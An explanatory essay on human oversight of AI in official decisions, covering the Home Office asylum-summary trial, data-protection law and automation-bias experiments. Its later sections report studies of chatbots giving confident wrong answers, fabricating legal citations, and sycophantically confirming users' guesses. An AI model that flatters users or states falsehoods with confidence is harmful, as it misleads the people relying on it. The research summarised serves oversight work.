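| Summarising | Reducing a long interview to a page | Competence |
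| Applying criteria | Checking whether the harm she fears is for a listed reason | Competence, if the criteria are unclear |
| Weighing the exceptional case | Considering that she lied at the border because a smuggler had her passport | Competence, and she is owed a hearing |
| Deciding | Granting or refusing asylum | Answerability, and what she is owed |
| Giving reasons | Writing a letter that her lawyer can challenge | Answerability |

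Officials don't always go through these steps in order, and a strange answer in an interview can change the question. But a mistake at an early step limits what anyone can do later. In Robodebt, officials framed the question as what people had earned on average, and calculating the average correctly could not fix that mistake. The official who makes the final decision has most of the formal responsibility, but much of the judgement may already have happened in earlier steps.

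### What the Home Office tested

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has tried using a language model for the summarising step, to shorten interview transcripts that can be 50 pages or longer. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the tool for eight weeks from May 2024, and 45 used it for another eight weeks from September. In each period, 15 others worked without it. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

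Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes a case instead of 72. But technical specialists had already checked every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial tested the tool and the checks together. If the Home Office dropped the checks and the error rate stayed the same, about one in eleven summaries reaching caseworkers would be faulty. If it kept them, the net saving would be 23 minutes minus the checkers' time, which it hasn't published.

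Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent felt it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office reports that 23 per cent were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people. Only six caseworkers answered the survey after the second phase, and the evaluators excluded their responses.

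Reviewers also assessed a sample of the decisions and judged a similar proportion sound with and without the tool. The Home Office didn't publish the sample size, so outsiders can't tell how big a difference the review could have missed. Outcomes for applicants of the most common nationality didn't differ significantly between the groups, but there were too few cases to check all the other characteristics, such as less common nationalities.

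The evaluators assessed whether caseworkers relied on the tool too much by asking them. None of the 11 people interviewed after the second phase thought a summary had influenced a decision or could, since it didn't replace any stage of the process. This is hard to reconcile with the survey. If a summary helps a caseworker understand a case, it affects what she thinks the case is about, and she decides on that basis. The evaluators also didn't report how often the approved summaries left out something a careful reader would have kept.

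The Home Office also tested a tool that searches and summarises its policy notes on applicants' countries. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes a case and affects an earlier step, choosing the evidence. In a November 2025 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), the minister Alex Norris says that all asylum decision-makers have access to the search tool and that the summary tool should follow in the new year. According to an undated answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department had not yet rolled out the summary tool. In an April 2026 answer about early use of both tools, Norris describes the summary tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). These answers don't establish whether caseworkers now use the summary tool routinely.

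Applicants may not know either. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, nobody tells them when caseworkers use the tools on their cases. In June 2026, Open Rights Group, which published *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), called for an independent investigation and for remedies for the applicants affected.

### Why a summary is already an interpretation

Suppose a woman says on page 4 of her interview transcript that she fled in March, after militiamen took her brother. On page 31, answering a question about her work, she says the same men had stopped paying at her shop and kept asking her where her brother slept. A summary might say, "The applicant fled after militiamen detained her brother. She ran a shop." Both sentences are true, but they leave out how the men treated her, so only her brother seems to have been in danger.

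Whoever writes the summary will keep the detail from page 31 only if they see that an answer about a shop is also about persecution. They need to understand the applicant's whole claim to see this, so government casework also involves the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts.

On page 40 she also says that she left "just after the New Year", which is consistent with March if she meant Nowruz, the Persian new year. Listing both dates in a summary will make her look inconsistent, and she could lose her case as a result, but giving only March hides the apparent discrepancy from a caseworker who might have asked about it. Writing either summary means implicitly judging whether to believe her.

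According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an online network for immigration lawyers, both Home Office tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising the sources. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English increases the risk of misinterpretation.

The Home Office left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. References like those Razeghi's criteria require would let a caseworker check that the brother disappeared in March. They wouldn't show her that the summary omits the shop, because a summary can't give a reference for something it leaves out. To find the omission, she has to read the transcript, and she will be reading it with the summary in mind.

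Caseworkers who read all 50 pages also choose what to include, and they miss things too. But a caseworker who has read page 31 can go back to page 4 and reconsider it before she decides. She can also explain why she thought the shop didn't matter. Different caseworkers tend to overlook different things, whereas a single tool that treats remarks about work as background would do so in every case. Human summaries may well be worse on average. To find out, caseworkers and the tool could summarise the same transcripts, and experienced asylum lawyers could then judge which omissions could have changed the result.

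### When a formula decides better

About seventy years of evidence counts against having people apply the criteria. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found that simple statistical rules nearly always predicted outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, at least as well as experts did. The experts weighed each case in their heads, while the rules combined a few recorded facts in a fixed way, such as by adding up points.

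*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts didn't do better against the rules. Experts did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews, which counts against the view that human judgement is especially useful when meeting the applicant.

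People also disagree with one another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum at the immigration court in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. With a gap that large, many applicants would have been better off with a formula.

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula, which doesn't take the injury into account. The fact that the smuggler kept the woman's passport may be of this kind. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions,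 and that they spoil more correct predictions than they fix wrong ones.

So competence is a weak reason for a general rule that people should apply the criteria. It favours human judgement only when the data leave out something unusual and important, and only if people can recognise such cases.

### Who chooses what to predict

Somebody had to design each of those formulas. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes defended even very crude formulas, but he thought experts were much better at choosing and coding the relevant information than at combining it, so they should select the evidence and leave the weighing to a formula. Machine learning can now select variables too, but only from what people chose to record.

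Somebody also has to choose what the system should predict. Studies of parole can compare a prediction with what happened later. For the woman, the question is whether militiamen would persecute her if she went home. If she gets asylum, nobody will find out, and if she doesn't, officials will seldom learn what became of her. A developer could instead train a system on past decisions, but it would then predict what caseworkers decide, including their inconsistencies, rather than who is in danger.

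Even a perfectly accurate probability would not settle the case. Let p be the chance that she would be persecuted, R the harm done by wrongly refusing her, and G the harm done by wrongly granting her asylum. Refusing then has an expected cost of pR, and granting one of (1 − p)G. Granting does less expected harm when pR > (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p > G / (G + R)

If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, she should get asylum whenever the risk is above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the risk has to be above 50 per cent. A formula can estimate the risk, but no record of past cases can show how much weight each mistake should be given. A government that buys a system with a built-in threshold accepts somebody's choice of those weights, perhaps without knowing that a choice was made.

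Parliament or a court can choose the target and the threshold once for thousands of cases, so this reply does not show that each applicant needs a person to apply them. The argument for human judgement in each case has to rest on broken-leg cases, where an unusual fact makes the usual prediction wrong, on the need for someone to answer for the decision, or on what applicants are owed.

### What the law requires

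Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The consent exception makes more sense if the rule protects something people are owed, and can therefore waive, than if the only worry is that machines decide badly.

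The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole, which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't have that information. SCHUFA and the lender could each point to the other, as Anna, Ben and Carla could.

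The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on a finding of fact that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as a preparatory step. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

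The ruling fits a summary less well than a score. A low score has an obvious consequence, but a summary contains no verdict, and it would be hard to show that summaries led caseworkers to refuse asylum in almost all cases. The ruling also doesn't bind British courts. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that treat a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. It keeps a general restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data, which asylum claims usually contain because they are so often about religion or politics. A caseworker who reads the transcript and weighs the evidence is clearly involved in a meaningful way, but it is much less clear whether that is true of one who reads a generated page and signs it.

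The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of systems. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to make every decision, and whether this kind of oversight works is a separate question.

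These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

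The Act's 2024 text also exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task", if they don't materially influence the outcome. A migration office in an EU country might argue that this covers a tool for summarising interviews. A regulator could accept that argument only if it believed that leaving out page 31 makes no difference to whether the woman gets asylum.

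## Whether people exercise judgement over generated output

The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay alert to automation bias, but a caseworker can know about the bias and still approve whatever is on her screen. Requiring a person to decide helps the applicant only if that person does more than approve the system's output. The Home Office asked its caseworkers whether the summaries had influenced them, but researchers can get a better answer by planting errors in the advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice.

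### Accepting what is wrong and missing what is absent

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone accepts wrong advice, like a doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia because a program diagnosed it, when the patient has a blood clot. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the program didn't flag it, like a caseworker who never learns that an applicant has a shop because the program's summary left it out. Omissions are harder to catch because wrong advice gives the reader something to check.

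Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises later work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip a check when they already have a lot to think about.

The effect can be large even when the advice is a single category. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced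 radiologists rated 79.7 per cent correctly when it was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

Fluent text might make both errors more likely. A person who isn't sure often hesitates, but a generated paragraph can read just as smoothly when it is wrong. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted the wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Meta AI's rate of such errors was 31.7 per cent and ChatGPT's was 6.7 per cent. Fluency can also hide an omission, because a paragraph with something missing still reads as complete, whereas a reader would probably ask about an empty box on a form.

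This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from 308 people who answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model. When the model's answer was correct and came without sources, participants agreed with it 78.2 per cent of the time if it included an explanation and 67.2 per cent if it didn't. But the explanations contained information as well as fluent wording, so the extra agreement may have been reasonable.

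### When people and AI do better together

The usual starting point for this research is a meta-analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

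g = (mean score of one group − mean score of the other) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half the typical spread of the scores.

Across 370 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The second comparison matters more for deciding whether a step needs a person, and its results varied widely.

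| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can do well, while a person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

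People added most when they were better than the AI at the task, perhaps because they could then also tell when to trust it. In one study, people alone classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right and the AI alone 73 per cent, but together they got 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone.

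Few of those systems were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, an almost entirely different set of studies produced the same pattern.

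People working with AI can get poor results by ignoring good advice as well as through automation bias. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which AI assistance didn't improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists. The team concluded that the radiologists had given the AI's advice too little weight. To tell the two problems apart, researchers have to look separately at cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

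### What wrong advice does to doctors and lawyers

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group given errors scored 73.3 per cent and the group given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

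If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. Everyone in the trial received advice, so this difference includes the lost benefit of good advice as well as any harm the wrong advice did.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw an answer and citations from CORA, a tool that looks up medical sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

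Errors like these do less damage when a system is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that an AI model for reading tissue samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that adopting a wrong output did harm in only 12. Experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples did worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Neither system was a chatbot giving advice in prose.

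Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, so it is weak evidence of whether they would catch a mistake.

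In law, the record of errors that people failed to catch is growing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of these are judges' orders. In a case before an American federal court in October 2026, the person who wrote the filings relied on an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw for some legal claims, and admitted not checking them. A made-up case is among the easiest errors to find, because anyone can look up the citation. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the tracker, because nobody knows how many lawyers used the same tools and checked the results properly.

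### Confidence that rises while accuracy falls

People who know they are unsure can ask for help or look again. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

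In one experiment, people without AI were right 28 per cent of the time, and their average confidence was 29.6. People who could consult the AI were right 10 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 75.9. They declined to answer 1 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for people without AI. This is closer to what Quattrociocchi calls "epistemia" than his news experiment was, because these participants read the output.

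The researchers then paid some people ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one. With AI available, accuracy rose from 10 to 17 per cent, but people still almost never declined to answer. The accuracy figures depend on the researchers' choice of an AI that gave bad advice, and newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People also have little reason to be suspicious in a film quiz. The rise in confidence is more worrying because the advice was nearly always wrong.

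Freire and colleagues describe a similar pattern in three experiments by Shaw and Nave. The 1,372 participants took a test of careful reasoning with optional help from an AI assistant. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without the assistant, but consulting the assistant made them more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

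People can become overconfident even when everything the AI outputs is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. If the rule is that the numbers increase, and a user thinks they must also be even, a chatbot that keeps offering sequences like 2, 4, 6 gives her correct examples that can never reveal her mistake. An ordinary chatbot hindered people's discovery of the rule as much as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it left them slightly more confident. Most trials with planted errors test errors of commission, so this is some of the better evidence on errors of omission.

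### Tests of remedies

A common proposal is that people should make up their own minds before they see the output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing it. The difference between 85 and 82 could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. Answering first took 688 seconds a case instead of 631, but this difference wasn't significant.

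The trial had no planted errors, and answering first protects people mainly against wrong advice. The AI's second opinion also wasn't very independent. In a sample of cases, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first. Still, recording people's initial answers would let a hospital or a ministry see how often the output changed their minds, as Chanda and colleagues could.

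*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared competing readings with a single line of reasoning. In the study, 101 American radiologists were each given 20 cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table shows how often radiologists agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

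| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help, in percentage points | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

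The list of five did worst, although it looks most like the variety of readings that Razeghi recommends. The researchers suggest that a long list seems complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it, which would be an error of omission. But the list ranked its diagnoses and gave little evidence for each, so a set of unranked readings with evidence might work better. Some of the agreement may also be coincidence, since a radiologist can make the same mistake as GPT-4 without following it.

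Step-by-step reasoning did best partly because GPT-4 was more often right in that format. The advantage survived a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the formats were all right or all wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which used a much older model, supports showing the reasoning. When the model's guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments did better than people who saw only the guess. But an explanation can protect readers only if they can find the mistake in it, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't undo the harm from biased recommendations.

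Tracing claims to sources had mixed effects in the CORA study. When CORA was right and a physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34 per cent if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians judged the support themselves. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its citation more generously, so the citation didn't necessarily change her mind.

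In a smaller study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. In 11 cases they answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

None of these trials compared people who had to write down their reasons with people who didn't. In the Pakistani trial, the scoring covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 points. So having to set out evidence isn't enough to prevent the errors, although they might have been worse without it. A caseworker can also ask the tool to draft her reasons, and then she could submit them without thinking the case through herself.

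The most promising result comes from a warning system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how accurate three other models had rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light will tend to be green when all the models share a mistake.

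Work on official decisions is scarcer. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, while an algorithm adapted the model-written analysis they saw. They made more accurate predictions and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Predicting reoffending resembles part of a parole decision, but a parole board must also decide how much risk is acceptable.

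It is unclear whether clinicians work faster or slower with a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a margin of error from about four minutes in one direction to five in the other. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4, but took longer. Careful checking may use up much of the time a tool saves.

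### Checking the answer and questioning the question

A person can check an output thoroughly without asking whether it answers the right question. Suppose a tool recommends a biopsy for a 90-year-old man with a lump, and his doctor confirms that this follows the guidelines. If the man has said he would refuse treatment whatever the biopsy showed, the recommendation is correct for most patients with such a lump but of no use to him. The doctor will notice this only if she thinks about what the biopsy is for.

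None of the experiments described here measured whether people notice such things. The researchers set the questions and scored the answers, so participants could not do well by saying that a question was the wrong one. Everett and colleagues came closest, because their scoring gave credit for sensible next steps, but the clinicians still worked on the task as set. About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from choices among fixed options, which leave even less room for such judgement.

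Researchers could test this by giving caseworkers accurate summaries that concentrate on the wrong question. For the woman whose brother disappeared, the summary might carefully compare all the dates in her account, although her claim depends on whether the militiamen would come after her. The researchers would count how many caseworkers went back to the transcript to look for evidence of that danger. Scoring the responses would take more work than scoring a diagnosis, because experienced asylum lawyers would first have to agree on what the caseworkers should have asked.

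### Whether to take the person out

If a person only makes a step worse, there is a good case for removing her from it. Let a be the share of outputs that are right when the system works alone, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right outputs that she spoils. Together they are right in a share of cases equal to

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is greater than a only when (1 − a)c > as, which is the same as

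c / s > a / (1 − a)

A reviewer improves the output of a system that is right half the time if she corrects errors at a higher rate than she spoils right answers. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the first rate must be more than nine times the second, and at 98 per cent it must be more than 49 times. As a system improves, a reviewer who used to make its output better may therefore start to make it worse, even if she works exactly as before.

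Some doctors may already be in this position. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. The figures for CORA imply that it was right on about 87 per cent of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its citations. Physicians using it were right in 82.6 per cent of all their answers. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

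Rajpurkar instead proposes dividing the work, so that AI reads the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments that divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

The case for removing human reviewers is strongest when researchers know the right answers, as they do for published radiology cases. Nobody can show in the same way that an asylum caseworker adds only errors, because officials rarely learn what happened to the people they refused. The formula also counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten minor decisions for every disastrous one she prevents lowers the accuracy rate but may still be worth having.

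Removing her could also mean losing the only person who might notice that the system is answering the wrong question. The experiments didn't measure this loss. Over time, people who stop reading scans may also lose the skill they would need to tell when the AI has gone wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results don't establish how working with AI affects skills.

A caseworker who approves every summary without reading the transcript provides none of these benefits. Removing her from that step would remove only the appearance of a check. She might do more good by spending that time in the interview, where she could still ask the woman what the men at the shop had wanted.
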